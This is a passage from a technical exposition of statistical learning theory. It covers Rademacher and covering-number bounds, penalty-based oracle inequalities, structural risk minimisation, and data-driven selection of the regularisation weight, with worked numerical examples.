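The term 4α can matter for classes that have small covers only above some fixed scale. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* attributes the factor 4 to the differences between successive approximations, whose bound ηⱼ + ηⱼ₋₁ approaches 2α instead of zero as the scales approach α. Choosing the covers jointly, so that successive approximations are closer together, reduces 4α to α. The coefficient cannot be below 1, because the class of all functions with values ±α at the sample points has Rademacher complexity α, although the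 zero function alone covers it at scale α. Norm balls do not benefit from this refinement, because they have covers at every scale. The refined bound also evaluates the entropy at α + t² instead of α + t, which slows the rate to n^(−1/3) with Maurey's covers.

### Direct bounds for norm balls

For norm balls, one can calculate the supremum in the Rademacher complexity without any cover. Let z = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. The largest value of w·z over ‖w‖₁ ≤ a is a times the largest absolute coordinate of z, because it is best to put all the weight on one feature. The supremum is therefore a maximum over only 2d functions, axⱼ and −axⱼ, each with a root mean square of at most ab. Massart's lemma gives

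Rad ≤ ab √(2 log(2d)/n).

This removes the extra logarithm and the large constant. For a = 5, b = 1 and d = 1,000, the three methods give the following bounds on the Rademacher complexity.

| Examples n | One cover | Chaining | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.97 | 4.6 | 0.195 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.197 | 0.12 | 0.00195 |

The difference arises because adding all weighted averages of a class's members does not change its Rademacher complexity, as Bartlett and Mendelson prove. The L1 ball consists of the weighted averages of its 2d corners, so it has the same complexity as the corners alone. But a cover must include separate representatives for the averages, and indexing them takes thousands of bits in Maurey's argument.

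Kakade and colleagues note that Ng's guarantee for L1-penalised methods, which combines Pollard's theorem with Zhang's covers, has the n^(−1/4) rate. They add that using Dudley's integral with the same covers would still leave extra factors of log n.

For Euclidean norms, the largest value of w·z over ‖w‖₂ ≤ a is a‖z‖₂. The cross terms in ‖z‖₂² average to zero over the random signs, so

Rad ≤ (a/n) √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ ab/√n.

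In a kernel space, k(xᵢ, xᵢ) replaces ‖xᵢ‖², which gives a bound computable from the sample. Neither d nor the smoothness of the kernel appears in it. If the inputs are orthogonal and all have length b, then ‖z‖₂ = b/√n for every choice of signs, and the bound is exact.

Kakade and colleagues derive these bounds and others from one theorem. When the inputs have p-norm at most b, for finite p ≥ 2, and the weights have dual norm at most a, they get ab√((p − 1)/n). The L1 ball corresponds to p = ∞, which makes this expression infinite, so they measure the weights by relative entropy instead and recover the bound with log(2d). The results match the regret bounds of online learning algorithms, which limit how much worse such an algorithm does than the best fixed weights. The corresponding risk bounds are larger by a factor of 2, which comes from symmetrisation.

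Bartlett and Mendelson show that, for functions with values in [−1, 1], Rademacher complexity can be estimated from one sample and one draw of the signs. In the normalisation used here, the estimate for n = 10,000 is within 0.027 of the true value with probability at least 95 per cent. Computing the estimate requires maximising the signed average over the class, which they describe as hard for the classes of interest, but the formulas above make this easy for norm balls.

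Doubling these bounds on the Rademacher complexity and adding the term from McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound on the uniform deviation. In the example with a loss interval of length 5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.39 + 0.07 = 0.46 for the L1 ball with 1,000 features. Pollard's theorem with Maurey's cover would need about 220 million examples for the same guarantee. With a million features, the direct bound rises only to 0.61. For a Euclidean ball with a = 5 and b = 1, it is 0.17 for any number of features.

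## How the penalty extends the bound to the whole class

A penalised learner chooses from a class of unbounded complexity, and no uniform deviation bound covers the whole class. The penalty confines the learned function to a ball whose radius depends on λ, and a uniform bound holds on that ball. The penalty can also offset a deviation bound that grows with the complexity of each function. This second argument gives an oracle inequality, which bounds the learner's risk by the best trade-off between risk and complexity in the whole class.

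### A ball from the zero function

Comparing the learned function with the zero function gives λΩ(f̂) ≤ R̂(0), so in L1-penalised logistic regression ‖θ̂‖₁ is at most B = (log 2)/λ. This radius does not depend on the data, so a theorem about a fixed ball applies. Let Δ be the uniform deviation on the ball. For any θ inside it,

R(θ̂) + λ‖θ̂‖₁ ≤ R̂(θ̂) + λ‖θ̂‖₁ + Δ ≤ R̂(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁ + Δ ≤ R(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁ + 2Δ.

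If θ lies outside the ball, λ‖θ‖₁ exceeds log 2, the risk of the zero function, so the inequality for θ follows from the inequality for θ = 0.

Since Δ is proportional to the radius B, we can write it as CB/√n. The bound then exceeds R(θ) by λ‖θ‖₁ + 2C(log 2)/(λ√n). The best λ is of order n^(−1/4), and so is the resulting excess. With 1,000 features in [−1, 1], n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the direct bound for the L1 ball gives Δ ≤ 0.092B. At λ = 0.1 the radius is 6.9 and 2Δ is 1.27, although the zero function has a risk of 0.693. The bound is loose because it uses the largest norm θ̂ could have.

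Schölpple, Liu and Steinwart (2026), in *Self-Regularized Learning Methods*, prove a general inequality of this form. For the logistic loss, or the tube loss with bounded labels, the excess risk is at most

A(λ) + K/(λ n^(1/(2+p))).

Here A(λ) is the smallest value of R(f) + λ‖f‖ minus the smallest value of R(f), p is the exponent in the entropy condition, and K depends on the failure probability but not on n or λ. The power of n is the same as for a single cover.

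The inequality also covers methods without an explicit penalty, provided that the norm of the learned function is at most a constant times the smallest norm that achieves the same empirical risk. For gradient descent from zero on a smooth convex loss, with small enough steps, the constant is 2. If f† is any function with the same empirical risk as the final iterate f_t, then no step increases the distance to f†, so ‖f_t − f†‖ ≤ ‖f†‖, and the triangle inequality gives ‖f_t‖ ≤ 2‖f†‖. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the data.

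### A bound for every function at once

Let F be the union of nested classes F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ …, and suppose that the uniform deviation of Fₖ is at most εₖ(n, δ′) with probability at least 1 − δ′. Choose weights wₖ that add up to at most 1, and allow class k the failure probability δₖ = wₖδ. By the union bound, the probability that any class violates its bound is at most δ. Otherwise, every f in F satisfies

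|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ pen(f), where pen(f) = εₖ(n, wₖδ)

and k is the index of the smallest class that contains f. The functions in Fₖ but not in Fₖ₋₁ form the k-th shell, and pen(f) is the same for all of them.

The shares of δ must shrink, since infinitely many equal shares would have an infinite sum. *Nonuniform Learning* (Sutherland, 2024) uses a common choice, wₖ = 6/(π²k²). Small shares loosen the bounds only slightly because the bounds depend on δₖ through its logarithm. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the term √(log(1/δₖ)/(2n)) is 0.013 for the first class, 0.020 for the tenth and 0.029 for the thousandth. In the earlier example with pseudo-dimension 10, the number of examples Pollard's theorem requires rises from 222,000 to 238,000 if the class is the tenth in the sequence.

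Krzyżak and Linder (1998), in *Radial Basis Function Networks and Complexity Regularization in Function Learning*, built their penalty from covering numbers in this way. In the notation used here, the penalty for class k can be any number s that satisfies

8Nₖ(s/8) exp(−ns²/(128M²)) ≤ δₖ,

where Nₖ is an upper limit on the covering number of the k-th loss class. Their classes are networks with k hidden units. Covers in the average distance on the sample allow these units to have jumps, which an earlier analysis by Barron, based on the maximum distance, excluded.

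If F is countable, each function can be a class of its own. Sutherland describes each function h by a string of |h| bits, in a code where no string is the beginning of another. The weights 2^(−|h|) then sum to at most 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of √((|h| log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n)) for losses in [0, 1]. A function with a 1,000-bit description has a penalty of 0.187 at n = 10,000. The code, like the order of the classes and their weights, must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because otherwise one could assign the shortest string to whichever function fits best.

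### The oracle inequality

Let f̂ minimise R̂(f) + pen(f) over F. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every f in F:

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + pen(f̂)

≤ R̂(f) + pen(f)

≤ R(f) + 2 pen(f).

The first line applies the deviation bound to f̂, the second holds because f̂ minimises the penalised empirical risk, and the third applies the deviation bound to f. Since f was arbitrary,

R(f̂) ≤ inf over f in F of [R(f) + 2 pen(f)].

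The complexity of f̂ does not appear in the result because the objective already includes the amount by which the empirical risk of f̂ could be too low. If pen(f) is the same for all functions, the inequality reduces to the 2ε lemma.

Suppose the lowest risks in three nested classes are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.22, and the penalties are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. Adding twice the penalty to the lowest risk in each class gives bounds of 0.44, 0.35 and 0.46, so the learner's risk is at most 0.35. An oracle who knew the true risks would choose the second class, and the learner gets the same bound without knowing them.

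The third line is looser than necessary, because it applies a uniform bound to a function that does not depend on the sample. Sutherland uses Hoeffding's inequality there instead. For losses in [0, 1], this replaces the second pen(f) with √(log(1/δ′)/(2n)) and raises the failure probability to δ + δ′. In the example, with n = 10,000 and δ′ = 0.05, the bound falls from 0.35 to 0.312.

The search over infinitely many classes can stop early. Once some function has a penalised empirical risk of 0.3, no class with a penalty above 0.3 can contain a better one, because the empirical risk is never negative. The same comparison, made with the zero function, gives the norm bound.

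### Structural risk minimisation

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, state the result for any method of estimating risk. Let f̂ₖ minimise the empirical risk over Fₖ, for a loss in [0, 1]. Suppose that for each k there is an estimate Eₖ of the risk of f̂ₖ such that, for all ε > 0,

P(R(f̂ₖ) > Eₖ + ε) ≤ c exp(−2mε²),

where c and m are positive constants and m acts as a sample size. Define the penalty

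pen(k) = Eₖ − R̂(f̂ₖ) + √(log k/m),

and let f̂ be the f̂ₖ with the smallest R̂(f̂ₖ) + pen(k). Then

E R(f̂) − R\* ≤ minₖ [E pen(k) + inf over Fₖ of R − R\*] + √(log(ce)/(2m)).

The term √(log k/m) acts as the weights. Since (ε + √(log k/m))² ≥ ε² + (log k)/m, it reduces the failure probability for class k to at most c exp(−2mε²)/k². These probabilities sum to less than 2c exp(−2mε²), so the risk of f̂ rarely exceeds its penalised empirical risk by much. The penalised empirical risk of f̂ is no larger than that of f̂ₖ for any k. The expected penalised empirical risk of f̂ₖ is at most the lowest risk in Fₖ plus E pen(k), because f̂ₖ fits the sample at least as well as the best function in Fₖ does. The penalty appears only once in the bound because the expected empirical risk of a fixed function equals its risk.

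For yes-or-no classifiers, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality supplies the estimate, with c = 1 and m = n/2. If Vₖ is the VC dimension of Fₖ, the theorem becomes

The expected excess risk of the penalised estimator f̂ is at most the smallest sum, over k, of the approximation error of Fₖ and its complexity terms, plus √(1/n): E R(f̂) − R\* ≤ minₖ [√((Vₖ log(2n) + log 4)/n) + inf over Fₖ of R − R\* + √(2 log k/n)] + √(1/n).

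Not knowing the right class in advance adds a term of √(2 log k/n), where k is the class's position in the sequence. With n = 10,000 and Vₖ = 10, the capacity term is 0.100, and the added term is 0.021 if the class is tenth in the sequence or 0.037 if it is thousandth. Sutherland's version, which uses Rademacher complexity, adds √(log k/n), or 0.015 and 0.026 for the same two positions. In Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, the estimates can also come from held-out examples or from other calculations on the training data.

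### From nested balls to a norm penalty

Sutherland derives a norm penalty by taking balls of radius r, 2r, 4r and so on. If a weight vector has norm above r, the smallest ball containing it has radius less than twice its norm, and the index of that ball grows only logarithmically with the norm. Dividing δ among the balls therefore adds a log log term, and the penalty is almost proportional to ‖w‖/√n.

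The norm bound from the zero function can replace the infinite sequence of balls by a finite one. Take the L1 example with 1,000 features, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and let the radii start at 0.01 and grow by 10 per cent at each step. The largest of 70 such balls has a radius of 7.2. With an equal share of δ for each, the direct bound gives a uniform deviation of at most 0.098 times the radius on every ball at once. Rounding the norm up to the next radius costs at most 10 per cent, so

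|R(θ) − R̂(θ)| ≤ 0.108‖θ‖₁ + 0.001

for every θ in the largest ball. With λ = 0.108, the norm of θ̂ is at most (log 2)/0.108 = 6.4, so θ̂ lies in that ball. The steps of the oracle inequality then give

R(θ̂) ≤ R(θ) + 0.216‖θ‖₁ + 0.002.

This holds for every θ, because the bound for a vector outside the largest ball is weaker than the one for zero. For ‖θ‖₁ = 1, the bound exceeds R(θ) by 0.22. The argument with a single ball gives an excess of 1.28 at the same λ.

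### Linear and squared penalties

Honorio and Jaakkola (2014), in *A Unified Framework for Consistency of Regularized Loss Minimizers*, start from a deviation proportional to the complexity of each function, which they call scaled uniform convergence. In the simplest case, |R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ C‖f‖/√n for all f. If the learner minimises R̂(f) + λ‖f‖ with λ ≥ C/√n, then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + C‖f̂‖/√n ≤ R̂(f̂) + λ‖f̂‖ ≤ R̂(f) + λ‖f‖ ≤ R(f) + 2λ‖f‖.

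The second inequality is the absorption step, in which the penalty covers the deviation of f̂ whatever its norm. If λ is smaller than C/√n, the penalty leaves (C/√n − λ)‖f̂‖ uncovered. The norm bound from the zero function limits this remainder to (C/(λ√n) − 1)R̂(0). When λ is half of C/√n, this limit equals R̂(0) and the guarantee is vacuous, although the learner may still predict well.

Logistic regression with fixed inputs satisfies the condition without any shells. Let R be the expected loss for new labels at the same inputs, and let pᵢ be the true probability that yᵢ = 1. The logarithmic terms of the loss cancel, which leaves

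R̂(θ) − R(θ) = −θ·z, with z = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ.

The deviation is therefore at most ‖θ‖₁ times the largest absolute coordinate of z. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the features limit that coordinate to √(log(2d/δ)/(2n)) for features in [−1, 1]. In the running example this limit is 0.023, so λ = 0.023 is enough, compared with 0.108 for random inputs.

Support vector regression penalises the squared norm, which is smaller than the norm itself when ‖f‖ < 1. It therefore cannot cover a deviation proportional to ‖f‖ without help from a constant. Expanding (√λ‖f‖ − C/(2√(λn)))² ≥ 0 gives

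C‖f‖/√n ≤ λ‖f‖² + C²/(4λn).

Using this inequality once for f̂ and once for f, we get

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + λ‖f̂‖² + C²/(4λn)

≤ R̂(f) + λ‖f‖² + C²/(4λn)

≤ R(f) + 2λ‖f‖² + C²/(2λn).

Honorio and Jaakkola use the special case λ = C/√n, in the form z ≤ z² + ¼.

λ needs no minimum value here, but the constant C²/(2λn) grows as λ shrinks. With C = 4, n = 10,000 and ‖f‖ = 2, the bound exceeds R(f) by 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16 at λ = 0.01, and by 0.81 at λ = 0.001 or λ = 0.1. The excess is smallest at λ = C/(2‖f‖√n), where it equals 2C‖f‖/√n, the same as for the linear penalty with λ = C/√n.

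The best weight for the squared penalty depends on the unknown norm of the comparison function, while the threshold C/√n for the linear penalty does not. If we set the squared penalty's λ for a norm of B and the right comparison function has norm 3B, the excess is 1.67 times the best value. Sutherland points out that for a convex loss the two penalties have the same set of solutions as λ varies, so they differ only in how λ must scale. The deviation bound does not involve λ, so these inequalities hold simultaneously for every permitted λ.

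If no function in the space attains the lowest risk, the norm of a good comparison function grows as its risk approaches the infimum. Schölpple and colleagues describe this with an exponent β between 0 and 1, assuming that the smallest value of R(f) + λ‖f‖² exceeds the infimum of R by at most a constant times λ^β. In a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, β = 1 exactly when some function attains the lowest risk. Combining this assumption with the bound for the squared penalty and choosing λ of order n^(−1/(1+β)) gives an excess risk of order n^(−β/(1+β)). The rate is n^(−1/2) for β = 1 and n^(−1/3) for β = ½.

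### Non-uniform learnability

With a linear penalty and λ = C/√n, the learner comes within ε of a comparison function f once n ≥ 4C²‖f‖²/ε². For C = 4 and ε = 0.1, this is 25,600 examples if ‖f‖ = 2 and 640,000 if ‖f‖ = 10. A class is non-uniformly learnable if some learner has such a guarantee with a sample size that may depend on ε, δ and f but not on the distribution.

For a class as rich as the Gaussian-kernel space, no learner has a guarantee that holds at one sample size for all f. By the argument with 2n equally likely inputs, for every n and every learner, some labelling makes the learner misclassify at least a quarter of new examples on average, so its expected logistic risk is at least (log 2)/4 ≈ 0.173. Functions in the kernel space can take any chosen values at 2n distinct inputs, so one of them equals +t or −t with the correct sign at each input. Its logistic risk is log(1 +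 e⁻ᵗ), which is 0.0067 for t = 5.

The oracle inequality is consistent with this example because the comparison function changes with n. If the inputs are far apart, its norm is about t√(2n), so the term 2C‖f‖/√n is about 2.8Ct at every sample size. For any fixed f, the same term tends to zero as n grows.

For yes-or-no classifiers, Benedek and Itai proved in 1994 that a class is non-uniformly learnable if and only if it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, as *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) recounts. Their result concerns distributions on which some classifier in the class makes no errors. To prove that such a union is necessary, Sutherland groups the classifiers by the sample size they require. Group k contains every classifier h for which k examples are enough for the learner to come within 1/8 of h's error rate with probability at least 6/7. Each group has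 finite VC dimension, because otherwise there would be a distribution on which one of its members makes no errors but the learner fails after k examples. Together the groups make up the whole class. Structural risk minimisation can use them as its nested classes, so it learns every class of classifiers that any method can learn non-uniformly.

The class of all yes-or-no functions on the positive integers is too rich to be a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. Suppose it were a union of classes Fₖ with finite VC dimensions Vₖ, for k = 1, 2, and so on. Choose disjoint sets Sₖ of Vₖ + 1 integers each. Since Fₖ cannot shatter Sₖ, some labelling of Sₖ matches no function in Fₖ. A function that has this labelling on every Sₖ belongs to none of the classes, which contradicts the assumption that their union contains every function.

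A weaker kind of guarantee lets the rate depend on the distribution as well. *A Theory of Universal Learning* gives a class that is learnable at an exponential rate in this sense but not non-uniformly learnable. Conversely, some countable unions of VC classes have arbitrarily slow rates when the distribution can be any that the union fits without error.

The dependence on f also affects how far the theory supports a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that anyone who wants these guarantees over a rich class has to trade fit for simplicity, whether or not the truth is simple. Simplicity here means the low capacity of a class, not the appearance of a single function. The argument justifies using a penalty but does not determine which classes come first. That order must be fixed before seeing the data, and the guarantee is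 weaker if the best function lies in a late class.

### How heavy the penalty has to be

One objection to structural risk minimisation is that its penalties are set for the worst-case distribution. Sutherland notes that minimising a loose bound biases the learner towards solutions that are too simple, so its performance depends on the quality of the theoretical analysis. If some function in the class has zero risk, the complexity penalty still shrinks at the 1/√n rate, although an error of order 1/n may be possible.

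The L1 example illustrates the size of this effect. The solution is the zero vector whenever λ is at least the largest absolute value, over the features j, of (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ½)xᵢⱼ. For a feature with values +1 and −1 that agrees with the label in a fraction q of the examples, this absolute value is |q − ½|. If every feature is like this, λ = 0.108 gives the zero vector unless some feature alone, possibly with its sign reversed, predicts the label with more than 60.8 per cent accuracy. With λ = 0.023, the threshold is 52.3 per cent. If the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the features, Massart's lemma shows that the largest of the 1,000 absolute values averages at most 0.0195. A penalty weight slightly above 0.02 therefore usually removes pure noise, and the weight from the uniform bound is about five times as large.

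Two steps of the proof together contribute a factor of 4. Symmetrisation contributes a factor of 2, which Sutherland says is essentially unnecessary for regression with Gaussian data and the absolute loss. The other factor of 2 comes from using the Lipschitz constant of the logistic loss, which is 1, although the loss's slope at zero has magnitude only ½.

A penalty that is too heavy loosens the bound, but the bound still holds. If λ = αC/√n with α ≥ 1, Honorio and Jaakkola's theorem bounds the excess over R(f) by (α + 1)C‖f‖/√n. With α = 5 this is three times the value for α = 1, so matching the α = 1 bound takes nine times as many examples. With α below 1 the absorption step fails. A penalty that is too heavy is therefore safer for the proof than one that is too light, but this doesn't imply that it gives the best predictions.

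Knowing more about the problem can justify a lighter penalty. *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection* (2025) proves an oracle inequality for choosing among least-squares models. It assigns each model a positive number that plays a role like that of log(1/wₖ). The main term that the penalty must offset is 2σ²χ², where σ is the noise level and χ² is the squared length of the projection of the standardised noise onto the chosen model. For a fixed model with D dimensions, χ² has mean D, so the required penalty per example is roughly 2σ²D/n. For D = 10, n = 10,000 and σ = 1, this is 0.002, whereas a penalty of order √(D/n) would be about 0.03.

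Bartlett and colleagues accept the objection to distribution-free penalties and propose estimating the penalty from the data. *Complexity regularization via localized random penalties* goes further by measuring capacity only over the functions in each class whose risk is close to the lowest, since the learner is unlikely to choose the others.

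## Choosing the penalty weight from data

The oracle inequality applies when the penalty weight λ comes from theory or is fixed before seeing the data. In practice, people try several values and use the data to choose one. The simplest method, hold-out selection, adds a term of order √((log k)/m) to the risk, for k candidate values and m held-out examples. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data, but without further assumptions its guarantees are no better. One can also compute the penalty itself from the sample or, given many related datasets, learn a single λ for all of them.

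### Hold-out selection

Fit the learner on a training sample with each of k values of λ, which gives functions f̂₁, …, f̂ₖ. Then compute the average loss of each function on m further examples, and keep the function with the lowest average. The held-out examples are independent of the training sample. Given that sample, the k functions are therefore fixed, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them. For a loss in [0, 1], the union bound puts all k held-out averages within

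√(log(2k/δ)/(2m))

of the corresponding risks, with probability at least 1 − δ. By the 2ε lemma, the risk of the selected function exceeds the lowest risk among the candidates by at most twice this amount. For m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.082 with 20 candidates and 0.103 with 1,000.

The excess risk from selection is smaller on average. The selected function's held-out average is no higher than that of the best candidate, whose held-out average equals its risk in expectation. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the expected maximum, over the k candidates, of risk minus held-out average. The calculation behind Massart's lemma bounds this expected maximum by √(log k/(2m)), which is 0.027 for 20 candidates and 0.042 for 1,000.

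These bounds do not depend on the richness of the function class, because the union bound runs over only k functions. If one of the candidates is the λ that theory recommends, the selected function satisfies the oracle inequality for that λ, with an extra term for selecting on the hold-out sample. This remains true even if other candidates are too small for the penalty to cover the deviation.

For the logistic loss, the risk added by selection also depends on the range of the loss, which is at most ‖θ‖₁ for features in [−1, 1]. Since we condition on the training sample, we can use the largest norm among the fitted functions instead of the limit (log 2)/λ. If that norm is 5, the average added risk for 20 candidates is 0.14.

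The list of candidates can be infinite if held-out averages serve as the risk estimates in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem. The theorem's two extra terms, √(log k/m) and 1/√(2m), add up to 0.055 for the twentieth candidate (k = 20) when m = 2,000. They note that Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, removes the square roots but requires a slightly larger penalty.

A finite grid leaves gaps between the candidates, but for support vector regression these gaps matter little. Comparing the optimality conditions for two weights λ and μ gives

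‖f̂_λ − f̂_μ‖ ≤ (|λ − μ|/λ) ‖f̂_μ‖.

With a Gaussian kernel, no prediction changes by more than the left-hand side. About 700 penalty weights, each 1 per cent above the last, cover the range from 0.001 to 1. Choosing among them with m = 2,000 hold-out examples and a loss in [0, 1] adds at most 0.040 to the risk on average.

Hold-out selection also leaves fewer examples for training. Many people therefore refit the learner on all the data with the selected λ, but the bound does not cover the refitted function. The best λ may also change with the sample size. If it scales like 1/√n, a λ tuned on 80 per cent of the data is about 12 per cent too large for the full sample.

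### Cross-validation

Cross-validation divides the sample into J folds of equal size. For each λ, it fits the learner J times, each time leaving out a different fold, and averages the losses on the omitted folds. Every example is used for validation once. The n validation losses are dependent because the J fitted functions share most of their training data and each fold helps to train the functions tested on the other folds. Hoeffding's inequality therefore does not apply to the average of these losses.

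The hold-out bound applies to each fold of cross-validation separately. By a union bound over the J folds and k candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ, every fold's average loss is within √(J log(2kJ/δ)/(2n)) of the risk of the function it tests. For each candidate, the average over folds is therefore at least as close to the average risk of its J functions. For n = 10,000, J = 5, k = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.046, compared with 0.041 for a single hold-out set of 2,000 examples. The guarantee is slightly weaker, although averaging usually makes the estimate more accurate. It does not cover the risk of a function refitted on all the data.

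*Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* proves bounds in terms of VC dimension for model selection with a validation sample or cross-validation. It assumes that the training and validation parts of each split are independent, but allows dependence between splits. The learner selects a model, meaning a subset of the function class, then fits a function from it on an independent sample. Under the paper's conditions, the selected model converges to the simplest one that contains a best function.

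How quickly this happens depends on the gap between the lowest risk overall and the lowest risk in any model that doesn't contain a best function. For 20 fixed functions and a gap of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 134,000 held-out examples to bring every estimate within half the gap. Predicting almost as well as the best candidate is much easier than identifying it, because a wrong choice may raise the risk by only 0.01.

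These results are better suited to choosing between feature sets or polynomial degrees than to choosing λ, because norm balls of different radii have the same pseudo-dimension. According to the paper, such pessimistic bounds may not be useful in practice.

### Penalties computed from the sample

In structural risk minimisation over nested classes F₁, F₂, …, a worst-case penalty can be too large for the actual distribution. For instance, if the inputs take only a few distinct values, even a very rich class has small covers.

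Lugosi and Nobel (1998), in *Adaptive Model Selection Using Empirical Complexities*, build the covers from the data. For each class, they use the first half of the sample to find the smallest radius r that satisfies r ≥ √(16 log N₁(r/2)/n), where N₁ is the covering number of the loss class on that half. They then build a smallest cover of radius r and pick the function in it with the lowest empirical risk on the second half. The penalty for class k is √((log N + 2 log k)/n), where N is the size of its cover.

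For losses in [0, 1], the expected excess risk over the Bayes risk is at most the minimum over k of the approximation error of Fₖ plus 13.66r̄ₖ + 5.2√(log k/n), where r̄ₖ is the radius defined in the same way from the expected covering number. The bound adapts to the distribution, but its constants are large. One example has the functions wx with |w| ≤ 1, labels of ±1, inputs of average size 0.5 and half the absolute loss. At n = 10,000 the radius is about 0.059, so 13.66r̄ₖ is about 0.81, even though the loss never exceeds 1.

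Lugosi and Nobel say that their method is not computationally feasible in general because smallest covers are hard to find. Bartlett and colleagues recover the main result with plain hold-out estimates and note that their bound may be substantially better.

Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* replaces the covers with one draw of random signs σᵢ. The penalty is twice the largest value of |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))| over the class, plus a confidence term. For yes-or-no classifiers, one can compute it by training on random labels. One flips the label of each example with σᵢ = +1 and finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the relabelled sample. If a fraction q of the signs are +1 and this classifier has error rate e, the largest signed average is q − e, for example 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08. Flipping the other labels instead gives the most negative average. A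 class that can fit random labels well therefore receives a large penalty.

Koltchinskii's oracle inequality bounds the risk by the minimum, over k, of the sum of three terms: the lowest risk in Fₖ, five times the expected uniform deviation of Fₖ, and a confidence term. The expected uniform deviation is the ideal penalty, but computing it requires knowing the distribution. For 20 classes, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the confidence term is 0.21.

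Maximal discrepancy, proposed by Bartlett and colleagues, is the largest amount, over the classifiers in a class, by which the error rate on the first half of the sample exceeds the error rate on the second half. It needs no random signs. The program that fits the classifier can also compute this penalty, by training on the whole sample with all the labels in the first half flipped. If the lowest error rate on the modified sample is e, the maximal discrepancy is 1 − 2e, so an error rate of 0.46 gives 0.08.

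Another version averages over many random relabellings, which gives twice the Rademacher complexity of the loss class on the sample. The table below compares the resulting bounds on expected risk for the twentieth class or candidate with n = 10,000. The hold-out row uses 2,000 of these examples for validation.

| Method | Capacity term | Remaining terms |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical covers | 13.66 × covering radius | 0.090 |
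| Maximal discrepancy | expected maximal discrepancy | 0.126 |
| Average over random signs | 2 × expected Rademacher complexity | 0.080 |
| Hold-out | none | 0.055 |

Label flipping works for the 0-1 loss because a classifier that is wrong about one label is right about the other, so its losses on the two labels add up to 1. The logistic loss lacks this property, since its values for the two labels differ by θ·x. For norm balls, the direct formulas for the Rademacher complexity give a computable penalty instead.

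### Learning λ across many tasks

All these guarantees concern one dataset, whose examples are independent draws from one distribution. A different problem is to choose a single λ for many related datasets, such as sales figures from different shops. Each dataset is then a task, consisting of a training set and a validation set, and the tasks are independent draws from a distribution of tasks. The chosen λ is the one with the lowest average validation loss over T observed tasks. The question is how large T must be for the expected validation loss of this λ on a new task to be within ε of the best that any single λ can achieve. The guarantee applies only to the average over tasks, so the chosen λ may be poor for any particular dataset.

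Uniform deviation theory applies with tasks in place of examples. Each λ defines a function that maps a task to a validation loss. If this class of functions has pseudo-dimension v and the losses lie in [0, H], order (H²/ε²)(v + log(1/δ)) tasks are enough. The examples within a task need not be independent. Although λ is a single number, v can be large, just as the one-parameter class sin(ωx) has infinite pseudo-dimension.

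Balcan and colleagues also apply this result to cross-validation on one dataset, by treating each random split as a task. Their bound gives the number of splits needed to choose a λ almost as good as the one chosen using all possible splits. The bound does not compare either choice with the λ of lowest true risk.

### The ElasticNet

The ElasticNet combines the two penalties by minimising

½‖y − Xθ‖² + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + ½λ₂‖θ‖²,

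where the rows of X are the inputs. Suppose we know which weights are non-zero and their signs s. If A is the matrix of the corresponding columns of X, the non-zero weights are

(AᵀA + λ₂I)⁻¹(Aᵀy − λ₁s).

For a fixed task, the validation loss is then a ratio of polynomials in λ₁ and λ₂ of degree at most 2d. The formula changes only where a feature enters or leaves the model. Each weight can be positive, negative or zero, so there are at most 3ᵈ formulas. Balcan and colleagues showed that at most d3ᵈ curves separate the regions where these formulas apply, and in 2022 they used this structure to derive a pseudo-dimension of order d².

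A year later, Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma's *New Bounds for Hyperparameter Tuning of Regression Problems Across Instances* reduced this to order d by using the limit of 3ᵈ on the number of different formulas. The signs of at most (d + 1)3ᵈ polynomials determine whether the loss exceeds a threshold. For T tasks, the curves on which these polynomials vanish divide the (λ₁, λ₂) plane into regions, and within each region every loss stays on one side of its threshold. The number of regions grows at most like the square of T(d + 1)3ᵈ · 2d. Pseudo-shattering T tasks requires 2ᵀ different patterns, which limits T to about twice the base-2 logarithm of that product, so T is at most of order d.

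For d = 100, a standard bound on the number of regions shows that the pseudo-dimension is at most about 370. If the losses are in [0, 1] and we subtract ½ from them, Pollard's theorem requires about 7.2 million tasks for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

The order d is the best possible, even for the lasso, which has only the L1 penalty. The proof uses d tasks that share one training set, chosen so that every subset of the d features is the set of non-zero weights at some λ. The i-th task has one validation example, with label 0, whose only non-zero feature is the i-th. Its loss is positive exactly when the i-th weight is non-zero, so with all thresholds at zero, varying λ produces every pattern.

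Later work extends these results. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) gives bounds that can depend less on d for favourable distributions. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) recovers the order-d bound from a general theorem about tuning several hyperparameters. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, sharpen the general upper bounds and prove matching lower bounds.

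### Regularised logistic regression

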